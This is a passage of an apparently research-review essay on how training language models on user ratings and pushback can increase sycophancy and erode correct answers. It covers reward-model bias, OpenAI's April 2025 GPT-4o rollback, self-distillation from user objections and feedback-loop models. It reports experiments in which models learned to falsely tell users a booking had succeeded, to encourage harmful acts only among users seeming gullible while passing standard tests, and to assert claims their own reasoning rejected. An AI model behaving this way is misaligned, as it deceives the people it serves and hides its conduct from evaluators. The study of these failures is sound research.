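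The agreeing replies had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and replies that corrected the user scored higher on the rest. Results were similar for all three reward models, which had between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters. The instructions may have changed the replies' tone as well as their content, so some of the preference could be for encouraging or confident language.

The scores predicted how optimisation would change agreement with users. The researchers generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more replies per prompt, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users more often than the supervised version it came from.

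Reward models learn from people's choices, which show a fairly weak bias toward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how much replies in three preference datasets validated what the user had said. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

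| Dataset and raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowdworkers in the role of users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People often preferred agreement most when the user was right, which counts against the explanation that raters simply want flattery. But if most users who state a fact are right, a model rewarded for agreeing with them may learn to agree with users who are wrong too, such as one who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on these datasets to test it.

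Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena has the ratings most like those in a chat product. Its large figure for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture that people reward agreement more in their own conversations. This is weak support, because the datasets differ in many other ways and a moral claim is harder to check than a claim about a capital city.

Shapira and colleagues think their results support replacing human judgements with explicit rules or supervision by other models. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges can introduce the same bias. They selected 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

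A 3-billion-parameter model trained with these judges agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the judges were instructed to favor the opposite values. The gap grew from 0.3 points at training step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000. Among twenty values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it, so a developer may be able to avoid much of the problem by checking what the grading instructions reward.

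### Penalising agreement with false claims

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any reply that agrees with a user's false claim:

λ = max(0, (1/k) × log(m_agree ÷ m_correct))

In the Sydney example, λ is one unit. That cancels the advantage of agreeing, so a 5% chance of agreeing stays at 5%. They prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing agreement, this one changes the rest of the trained model's behaviour least, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The penalty does not undo existing sycophancy, so a model that agreed 30% of the time before training would still do so afterwards.

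To apply the penalty, a developer has to know which claims are false and recognise agreement even when a reply only implies it. Penalising all agreement would remove the need to check facts but could make the model reluctant to accept true statements. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar side effect from another method, which adjusts a model's internal activity to suppress sycophancy. The adjustment also reduced agreement with correct factual claims, by 30% in neutrally framed prompts and 3% in casual ones.

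Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. However, that experiment used the reward to choose among finished replies, not to train the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has publicly linked users' ratings to a rise in sycophancy in a product that, by its own count, 500 million people used each week. It released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). Users found that the new version flattered them, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged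 them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company said user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

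Giving users' ratings more weight could make agreeing with a false claim score higher than correcting it, even if the primary reward and users' ratings for each reply stay the same. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reply agreeing with a false claim about Sydney gets one unit less than a correction from the primary reward, but 0.8 units more from users' ratings. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, agreeing scores 0.82 units lower overall. If the primary reward has only 40%, agreeing scores 0.08 units higher.

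OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. The A/B result offers little reassurance because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped train the model. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users.

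A New York Times investigation, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model that spring, and that OpenAI overruled the team after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It planned to keep using feedback but give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

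OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a release, and let some users try new versions early. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI later revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. An October 2025 revision added examples of how to respond to distressed users without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs, and an August 2026 revision clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

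OpenAI did not report any loss of factual accuracy in either of its statements about the episode. The company had promoted the update as better at solving science and mathematics problems, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Releases Improved GPT-4o With Memory Saving, Enhanced STEM Problem-Solving*, but Neowin noted that it published no new benchmark results. The update did well in offline tests, which covered mathematics and coding, so a broad decline is unlikely. However, such general tests could miss changes to particular facts, and OpenAI has not published a before-and-after comparison.

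OpenAI said that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect in a controlled test. Putting a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Training data from chats with memory on may therefore contain more agreement with false claims than data from chats without it.

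### Models that learn whom to mislead

Training on ratings can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model on ratings from users simulated by other models. They used KTO in repeated rounds, each with new conversations from the latest version of the model and new ratings of them.

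In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, and the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Similarly, a person who asks for Australia's capital without knowing it can judge how confident and pleasant the answer is, but not whether it is right.

In another setting, the assistant acted as a therapist for people who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of users respond this way and gave them descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It also learned to target the users who rewarded encouragement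 when their descriptions did not mention gullibility.

A model could presumably learn in the same way to confirm that Sydney is Australia's capital only for users who seem likely to reward agreement. Ordinary tests might not reveal this. Scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests often did not change even when all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting rewarded it, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

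One possible safeguard is to have an outside annotator veto bad examples before training. Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as the annotator, so their results may not apply to human reviewers. They tried a general instruction to identify harm, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used vetoed replies as negative examples. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best.

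The vetoes failed in two ways. In the therapy and political conversations, the annotator recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them from borderline examples that had passed. In the booking conversations, the vetoes stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. It began talking users out of their trips instead, for example by bringing up the weather in New York, which the annotator found harder to recognise as harmful.

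Adding ordinary safety examples did not help much either, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But they improved the models' scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

These experiments show what a model can learn from flawed ratings, but not how often real ratings have such flaws. The researchers built the flaws into the simulated users and acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Similar behaviour appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

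### Does a habit of agreeing change answers to neutral questions?

Shapira and colleagues apply the reward-tilt theorem to sycophancy by considering prompts in which the user has conveyed a false view. A neutral question conveys no such view, so the theorem does not predict any change in how the model answers it.

Some evidence suggests that sycophantic models keep their knowledge. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues that traced sycophancy to the model's later layers, where the user's view overrides facts the model has learned. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, agreement with false claims was 93% when the prompt's framing was casual, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it was expert. A model that had lost the facts probably wouldn't recover them when the framing changed.

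Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real chats in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, ranging in size from 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

Much of the warm models' increase in errors did not depend on having a user to agree with. When users expressed no opinion, the warm models' error rate on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine was 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The difference was 11 points when users added a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points when users said they were sad but stated no false belief.

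Fine-tuning alone does not seem to explain this. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same chats rewritten in a cold, direct style, and those models were about as accurate as the originals or better. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the difference from 7.4 points to 7.0.

It is less clear that the warm models had lost their beliefs. Four of the five did about as well as before on the MMLU general-knowledge test, while the smallest lost 8.6 points. The extra mistakes appeared in answers the models wrote freely, and the researchers suggest that warmth changes how models balance accuracy against other aims in such answers. Some of the questions were designed to test common falsehoods, so their wording may have hinted at a mistaken view. The error rate rose by 4.9 points on trivia questions, which are the most like asking for a capital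 city.

The warm models learned from examples of a style, not from users' ratings. Ratings might have the same effect if people reward warmth over correctness, which Ibrahim and colleagues mention as a possibility. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made models' statements more indifferent to the truth, but this can happen without changing which answer a model favours. None of these studies trained a model on real users' ratings and then compared its answers to neutral factual questions with those of the original model.

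If ratings reduce accuracy by making models warmer, the resulting errors may not match anything users believe. A model might give worse medical answers because people rewarded it for comforting them, even if nobody had told it anything false about medicine.

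## What does a model learn when users dispute a correct answer?

When an assistant correctly says that Australia's capital is Canberra, a user who replies "No, it's Sydney" gives the developer more to train on than one who presses thumbs-down, because the reply names another answer. What the next version learns depends on how much the assistant concedes and on the training method. With one recent method, the more an objection lowers the model's confidence in "Canberra", the more training reduces its chance of giving that answer to any user.

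### A single objection

In an older experiment cited by *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models. The result depends heavily on the model, the question and what the user says, so no single figure describes the models of 2026.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. After a model had answered a question, they added one line from a user and asked for the answer again. Models sometimes change an answer without any pressure, so the researchers repeated each conversation without the user's line and subtracted the result. On 240 moral questions with two possible verdicts, the user's line raised the share of changed answers by these amounts, in percentage points:

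| Model | User states the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 showed no measurable change. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. A user who says "No, it's Sydney" applies both kinds at once, so testing only one could be misleading.

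On average, models gave way almost 40 percentage points more on questions they were unsure about, but they also gave way on questions they had answered consistently. In the three models most affected by stated opinions, about half of the total effect came from questions that the model had answered the same way 21 times out of 21. For most large models, the question of Australia's capital is presumably in this group.

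Changing an answer can also improve it. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation under pressure, and it dropped wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones when the user stated the opposite view. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without writing out any working, and it dropped right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. A model can't recalculate a fact such as a capital city, so Sonnet's approach may not help much with that kind of question.

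Small models handle pushback worse. The two models tested in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) abandoned correct answers in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, while the same pushback led them from a wrong answer to the right one in only 12.5% and 14.0%. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found that pushback changed three to five times as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right in models with 1 billion parameters. By 7 billion parameters, the two numbers were about equal.

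Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of an objection from the effect of the answer it contains. In open models, a plausible wrong answer from the user led the models to replace many correct answers with it. "I think that's wrong" on its own unsettled correct answers without moving them toward any particular alternative, and rarely corrected wrong ones. Huang and Zhang's results for the two Claude models that gave way most to a bare challenge don't necessarily conflict with this. Their moral questions had only two verdicts, so disputing one implied the other, whereas "That's wrong" doesn't indicate which of Australia's other cities to name.

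### Beliefs stated in advance, and unclear corrections

Some users state a mistaken belief when they ask a question. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches, sometimes adding "I think the answer is Yes" or "I think the answer is No". The models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

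With reasoning switched on, Qwen-Plus answered 61.3% of questions correctly when the user gave no view, 56.1% when the user stated the wrong answer, and 71.0% when the user stated the right one. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning lost accuracy whichever answer the user stated, falling from 51.5% to 47.4% when the user was wrong and to 48.1% when the user was right. Much of its loss may therefore come from the extra sentence itself, not from deference to the user. This may also partly explain why the model looked especially easy to sway when the user was wrong, with 12.1% of its correct answers becoming wrong and 18.4% becoming "uncertain".

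Telling the models not to accommodate the user often reduced agreement with false beliefs, but it also made DeepSeek and the third model, Doubao, answer "uncertain" more often. Training on these "uncertain" replies might make a model less likely to answer "Canberra" without teaching it to answer "Sydney".

Even a model that disagrees may not do so clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes seven models' replies to people who asked for study resources or academic papers about a false statement. The models pushed back in 65.3% of replies across five languages, and 29.4% of all replies mixed pushback with affirmation. The average reply was 46.7 lines long, with the disagreement in only two or three lines.

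The researchers then showed some of these replies to 300 people. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit statement that the claim was wrong reliably lowered belief in it. English speakers still rated the claim inaccurate only 46.7% of the time after an explicit correction, compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, only indirect pushback combined with affirmation significantly changed beliefs.

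A missed correction could affect training data as well as readers. If a user misses the correction that Australia's capital is Canberra, their next message may ask for hotels "in the capital, Sydney". A developer who looks only for messages that openly dispute an answer would not recognise this one as a false correction.

### Repeated objections and long conversations

Users sometimes keep objecting. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a confident, mistaken user who invented a new argument on each turn. They started with 100 questions that each contained a false assumption, and counted the assistant as having collapsed when it asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own voice.

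| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include 2 to 8 questions per model on which the first reply already did not state the truth. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, though a human who checked a sample agreed with its verdicts on these questions 86% of the time.

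In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave way on the twelfth turn. In its written reasoning, it had called agreeing a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. Among models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the analysed cases where the model gave way. These models had not lost the fact during the conversation, but training on the final replies would teach them to state something they did not believe. In the experiments of *Knowingly Wrong*, such training could affect behaviour on unrelated subjects.

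Twenty-five turns is far more than most people attempt. Conversations in WildChat average 2.54 turns, according to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), so the five-turn figures are probably more relevant to ordinary chat data. Repeated pressure doesn't always increase sycophancy. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, Grok 4.2's average rate of sycophancy in its reasoning was 37.13% under single-turn pressure and 10.85% under multi-turn pressure.

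Long conversations can also change a model's opinions. Geng and colleagues asked models about moral dilemmas and whether to answer potentially unsafe requests, then had them debate another model for ten rounds. Afterwards, GPT-5 gave a different answer 54.7% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. When the other model used preset persuasion techniques instead, GPT-5 changed its answer 72.7% of the time. The models' stated views changed mostly early in the conversation, while changes in the actions they chose continued to grow as it went on.

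A model can change its answers even when nobody argues with it. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after reading long texts. Removing the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce the effect, which suggests that the general slant of a text mattered more than any particular claim.

These are large shifts, but the questions had no agreed correct answer, and the researchers chose safety requests on which models already disagreed. A model's answer about Australia's capital should be harder to change. The changes also existed only in the context, so they can reach other users only if the company trains on the conversations.

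### How an objection becomes a training signal

Kleine Buening and colleagues, who train on the user's next message, in effect make the model its own teacher, an approach called *self-distillation*. For one exchange about Australia, it works like this:

1. The user asks for the capital, the assistant replies "Canberra", and the user writes "No, it's Sydney".
2. The developer adds the objection to the original prompt, labelled as a future message from the user, with an instruction to use it as a guide to answering.
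3. The model reads its old reply again under this new prompt and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token. It doesn't write a new reply.
4. Training makes each token more likely if its probability rose, and less likely if its probability fell.

The signal for each token is

signal = log p(token | conversation, next message) − log p(token | conversation)

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the reply. Suppose, as a simplification, that "Canberra" is one token and the model originally gave it a probability of 0.95. If the objection lowers this to 0.60, the signal is log(0.60 ÷ 0.95), or about −0.46. If the model holds firm at 0.94, the signal is only about −0.01. Words such as "the capital is" would get signals close to zero, because the objection gives the model no reason to change them.

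The objection appears only in the prompt used for scoring, while the update changes how the model answers the original prompt, which contains just the question. The method therefore changes what the model says before anyone objects, unlike training on an apology, which teaches it what to say after an objection. When the model concedes to one user, its answer to everyone changes slightly, which is belief erosion if the original answer was correct. This applies most directly to the first objection in a chat, since later exchanges already have the dispute in their history.

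A confident model has some further protection. In a simplified case with only two possible answers, the push on the log-odds of Canberra is proportional to

(1 − p) × signal

where p is the model's current probability of saying Canberra. At 0.95, a signal of −0.46 gives a push of only −0.023. But the model rescores its replies with its updated weights as training goes on, so both factors can grow. Going from 0.95 to 0.60 cuts the odds of Canberra by a factor of about 13. If training had already reduced the probability to 0.80 and the same objection again cut the odds by that factor, it would fall to 0.24. The signal would then be about −1.2 and the push −0.24, ten times as strong as at the start. A belief could erode slowly at first and then quickly, unless other users' messages pushed the other way.

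Users who ask for Australia's capital, read "Canberra" and move on to another subject would do little to offset those who dispute the answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that signals were close to zero, and occasionally weakly positive, when the next message was unrelated to the reply, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email.

The size of the concession also depends on the scoring prompt, which instructs the model to use the user's message as a guide. The model may therefore give way more than it would in an ordinary conversation, so rates of giving way in chat can't simply be converted into training signals. A developer could change this prompt, for example by telling the model to ignore factual corrections it has good reason to think are false. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback, though their main experiments used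 the instruction without them.

The paper also interprets mathematically what the method optimises. If users choose their messages according to how much they value the reply, and the model makes statistically ideal updates on those messages, the average signal for a reply equals its value to the user minus a normalising term. The false reply may be the most valuable one to a user who wants to hear that Sydney is Australia's capital.

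### Which facts are most exposed

The method passes on a model's concessions, so the facts most at risk are those the model concedes when users dispute them. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied how this tendency to concede develops across 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories. They wrote a verdict on a moral question as the assistant's reply, had a user oppose it, and measured how often the model then changed the verdict.

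Most models already gave way to users before post-training, which raised the average rate in some cases and lowered it in others. But the pattern of which questions they gave way on most formed mainly during post-training. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern for Tülu-3 8B from other versions, after accounting for what the models' answers without pressure could explain. Using the model's own checkpoint after preference tuning removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a sibling trained from the same base by another route removed 19%.

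If the pattern for these moral questions also holds for facts, a developer could not assume that a new model would stick to the same facts as a related model when users dispute them. The developer would have to measure how far the new model gives way before training it on pushback.

### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four open models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback, a curated subset of WildChat. They also trained Qwen3-8B on an equally large random sample of uncurated WildChat exchanges.

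| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before | After curated chats | After uncurated chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general quality of replies | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The method made the model better at following instructions without a broad loss of knowledge. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, went from 36.6% to 36.5% after training on the curated chats. Ordinary fine-tuning on the assistants' replies in the same chats did much worse, lowering the smaller Qwen3-4B's MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2. This was probably because many of the replies came from older, weaker models and users had been dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations.

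These results are good evidence that real follow-up messages are useful overall. They provide little evidence about false corrections, because the researchers did not test those separately and general benchmarks could easily miss their effects. The replies in the chats also came from older assistants, not from the models in training. Those assistants probably made more mistakes than a current one would, so a larger share of the objections to their answers may have been justified.

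Other tests, with simulated users who wanted a particular style, found that consistent messages can change a model quickly. After about 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual replies, more than 85% of Qwen3-4B's answers suited that user better than the original model's did. When the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new preference. A model's belief in a well-documented fact is probably harder to change than its style, but the reversal suggests that later messages might also undo an error.

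Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and warn that users could exploit it to steer a model over time. Irrelevant messages mostly have little effect, but a false correction such as "No, it's Sydney" is highly relevant to the answer it disputes.

### Training on the answer given after a complaint

Another approach is to have a model revise the disputed reply and then train on the revision. Jin and colleagues at Meta developed a version in which a model first picks out messages where users refine their request or give feedback. These made up 26.51% of all user messages in WildChat and 83.15% of user messages after the fifth turn, although many only asked for something more or different. The model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrites its reply using the feedback. Direct preference optimization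 trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original reply, given the conversation up to the original request and a summary of the user's preferences.

If the assistant said "Canberra" and the rewrite says "Sydney", the pair trains the model to prefer Sydney when someone asks the plain question. If the rewrite keeps Canberra, both replies name the right city, and the pair doesn't train a preference between the two. A pair favours Canberra over Sydney only when the assistant said Sydney and a user corrected it. So if a model nearly always answers Canberra, almost all the pairs that compare the two cities will favour Sydney. This is close to the one-sided condition in which the DPO formula sets no limit on how far the odds can move.

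Self-distillation uses how much the model concedes to a user, while rewriting uses only whether it concedes. Suppose 10,000 users object to "Canberra" and the model still gives it a probability of 0.94 after each objection. Self-distillation produces 10,000 signals of about −0.01. Rewriting could produce around 600 false answers, each of which counts as much at the start of training as any other preferred rewrite. A developer could reduce the number of false answers by always taking the model's most likely answer, or by having a more knowledgeable model write the revisions.

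The developer could also simply train the model to imitate its final reply, with the dispute left in the prompt. For a chat that begins with the question about Australia, the three methods have different effects:

| Training method | If the assistant gives way | If it holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the reply after the objection | Learns to say Sydney after an objection | Learns to keep Canberra after an objection |
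| Self-distillation | Becomes less likely to say Canberra when first asked | Changes very little |
| Prefer the rewrite to the original | Learns to prefer Sydney when first asked | Learns to prefer another way of saying Canberra |

Imitation mainly risks teaching sycophancy, although the habit could spread to neutral questions. The other two methods act on the neutral answer directly.

Jin and colleagues report that training on rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. For this experiment, they took 10,000 mathematics solutions known to contain errors and had simulated users point to the faulty steps. The complaints were all correct by design, so the result shows the value of accurate criticism but doesn't show what happens when the user is wrong.

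The instructions for the rewrite may also affect what the model learns. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) describes preference tuning on rewrites based on either the user's next message or their private thoughts about the reply. Its prompt says that the user was dissatisfied and asks for revisions that "better satisfy the user". A model could follow that instruction by explaining more clearly why Australia's capital is Canberra, but agreeing that it is Sydney would often be easier.

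Jin and colleagues discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original, and found this filtering essential when conversations are noisy. It would stop some false rewrites, but the reward model's scores depend partly on the user's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* showed that even ordinary reward models sometimes give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. The filter could therefore keep a rewrite that says "Sydney" and discard one that still says "Canberra".

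## Do errors grow when each version learns from conversations with the last?

Errors can grow across versions if users approve a false answer more often than the true one and nothing outside the chats corrects the error. If a model starts naming Sydney as Australia's capital slightly more often, more users see that answer, some approve it, and the next version may train on their approval. Nobody has published a test of this loop with real users and a fact like this one. The evidence comes from recommender systems, mathematical models, and experiments that retrain small models many times.

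### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which videos, songs or products to show people and learns from what they click. People mostly click on what the system shows them, so it partly creates the data it later trains on.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studied how recommendations change people's interests. It represented a user's interest in an item as a number that changes a little each time the system shows the item. It called the interest degenerate if it eventually strays arbitrarily far from where it began, and proved that this happens under mild conditions if the system never stops showing the item. One sufficient condition is that each showing has a chance of raising the interest when it is above some level, and a chance of lowering it when it is below that level. If each change is also limited in size, and extreme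 interests become more extreme on average, the interest moves without limit in one direction and does not return.

In this model, the recommender can only change how fast the user's interest degenerates. In simulations, systems given the user's exact interests narrowed them fastest, systems that had to learn them by trial and error were slower, and one that chose items at random was slowest. Jiang and colleagues propose continually adding new items so that the system never has to show any item indefinitely.

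In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users choosing among recommended and new items. When they trained the recommenders once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than ideal recommendations would have made them, and the effect then faded. When they retrained the recommenders at every step on all earlier choices, users' behaviour kept growing more alike without making them better off, even though the simulation held their tastes fixed. The users who got the least value from their choices were generally the ones whose behaviour had converged most.

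### Where the analogy with facts fails

Film recommendations can change a person's taste, but Australia's capital is Canberra whatever an assistant says. People also learn the capital from school, maps and news reports, so correct information keeps entering the chats from sources other than the assistant.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how much difference a little outside information can make. In the simplest version, the average outcome that the next model learns from is

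outcome = α × signal + β × last model's prediction

The signal is something the model doesn't affect, such as the quality of a video. The β term is the model's own influence, for example because a site gives more prominence to videos that it predicts people will watch for longer. If the developer penalises large predictions with strength δ, retraining gives

new prediction = (α × signal + β × old prediction) ÷ (1 + δ)

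An error in the first model shrinks each round as long as the size of β is less than 1 + δ. For example, if α is 0.1, β is 0.9 and there is no penalty, most of each outcome comes from the previous model, but the original error still shrinks by a tenth per round, leaving about 35% of it after ten rounds. If β is above 1, a large enough penalty still makes the predictions settle at values proportional to the signal.

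This is reassuring about errors that a model invents, but less so about errors that come from users. Hardt's signal is the part of the data that doesn't depend on the model, and it can be false. Many people thought Sydney was Australia's capital long before chatbots existed, and retraining could settle on their mistake as easily as on a fact.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out another difference in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*: a recommender tailors its choices to each user, whereas a chatbot mostly learns from all its users together. One group's mistake can therefore affect the answers everyone gets. Jiang and colleagues' remedy of adding new items, such as videos, would not help here, because a factual question such as the capital of Australia has only one correct answer.

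### An illustration with invented numbers

In a toy model of this loop, a share u of users believe that Australia's capital is Sydney, and the rest know that it is Canberra. The mistaken users rate answers k times as often as the others, perhaps because answers that look wrong annoy them. All users tend to approve answers that match their own view. Each new version says Sydney or Canberra as often as that answer appeared among the last version's approved answers.

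The false answer gains ground if mistaken users supply more than half of the ratings, which happens when

k × u > 1 − u, or equivalently u > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

The mistaken users have to be a majority if everyone rates equally often, but 20% of users is enough if the mistaken ones rate four times as often as the rest.

Suppose u is 0.3 and k is 4, and users approve 90% of answers that match their view and 10% of those that don't. For every 700 ratings from people who know Australia's capital, there are 1,200 from people who have it wrong. If all 1,900 ratings were of the answer "Sydney", 1,150 would be approvals, compared with 750 if all were of "Canberra". Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the false answer by 1,150 ÷ 750, or about 1.53. If 5% of answers are false at the start, about 31% are false after five rounds.

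The developer could add checked examples that give the right capital. If these make up a share c of the training examples on this question, and p is the old share of false answers, then

new share of false answers = (1 − c) × 1.53p ÷ (1 + 0.53p)

| Checked examples | At the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 31% | 79% | 100% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 22% | about 43% |
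| 40% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

While the false answer is rare, each round multiplies its share by roughly (1 − c) × 1.53. If c is above about 35%, this factor is less than 1 and the false answer dies out. With fewer checked examples, the false answer still spreads, but it levels off before taking over. As with ratings, only examples about the disputed fact count.

Two of the model's assumptions are pessimistic: that every mistaken user names the same city, and that each version has only the last one's approved answers to learn from. If a company starts each update from the same pretrained base, that base's tendency to answer Canberra would act somewhat like the checked examples. But preference tuning can move a language model further in one round than copying the approved answers would.

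Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved more general results of this kind in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They were thinking of image generators whose users pick their favourite of several images, with the next model trained on the picks. When users choose from very many images, each round multiplies an image's probability by e raised to its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Five rounds therefore have the same effect as one round of RLHF at strength 5 in the reward-tilt formula, so a series of weak updates can add up to strong optimisation.

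A model trained only on users' picks eventually produces only the best-liked images that the original model could make. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that mixing in original data at every round limits how far the model can move from the original, although it still shifts towards what people like. Original data may not be enough if some users choose maliciously. In experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), malicious choices led an image generator to produce more of the images that users liked less, and mixing in real data did not restore the balance users preferred. Image quality hardly fell, so a quality check could have missed the change.

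### Nightly training on users' reactions

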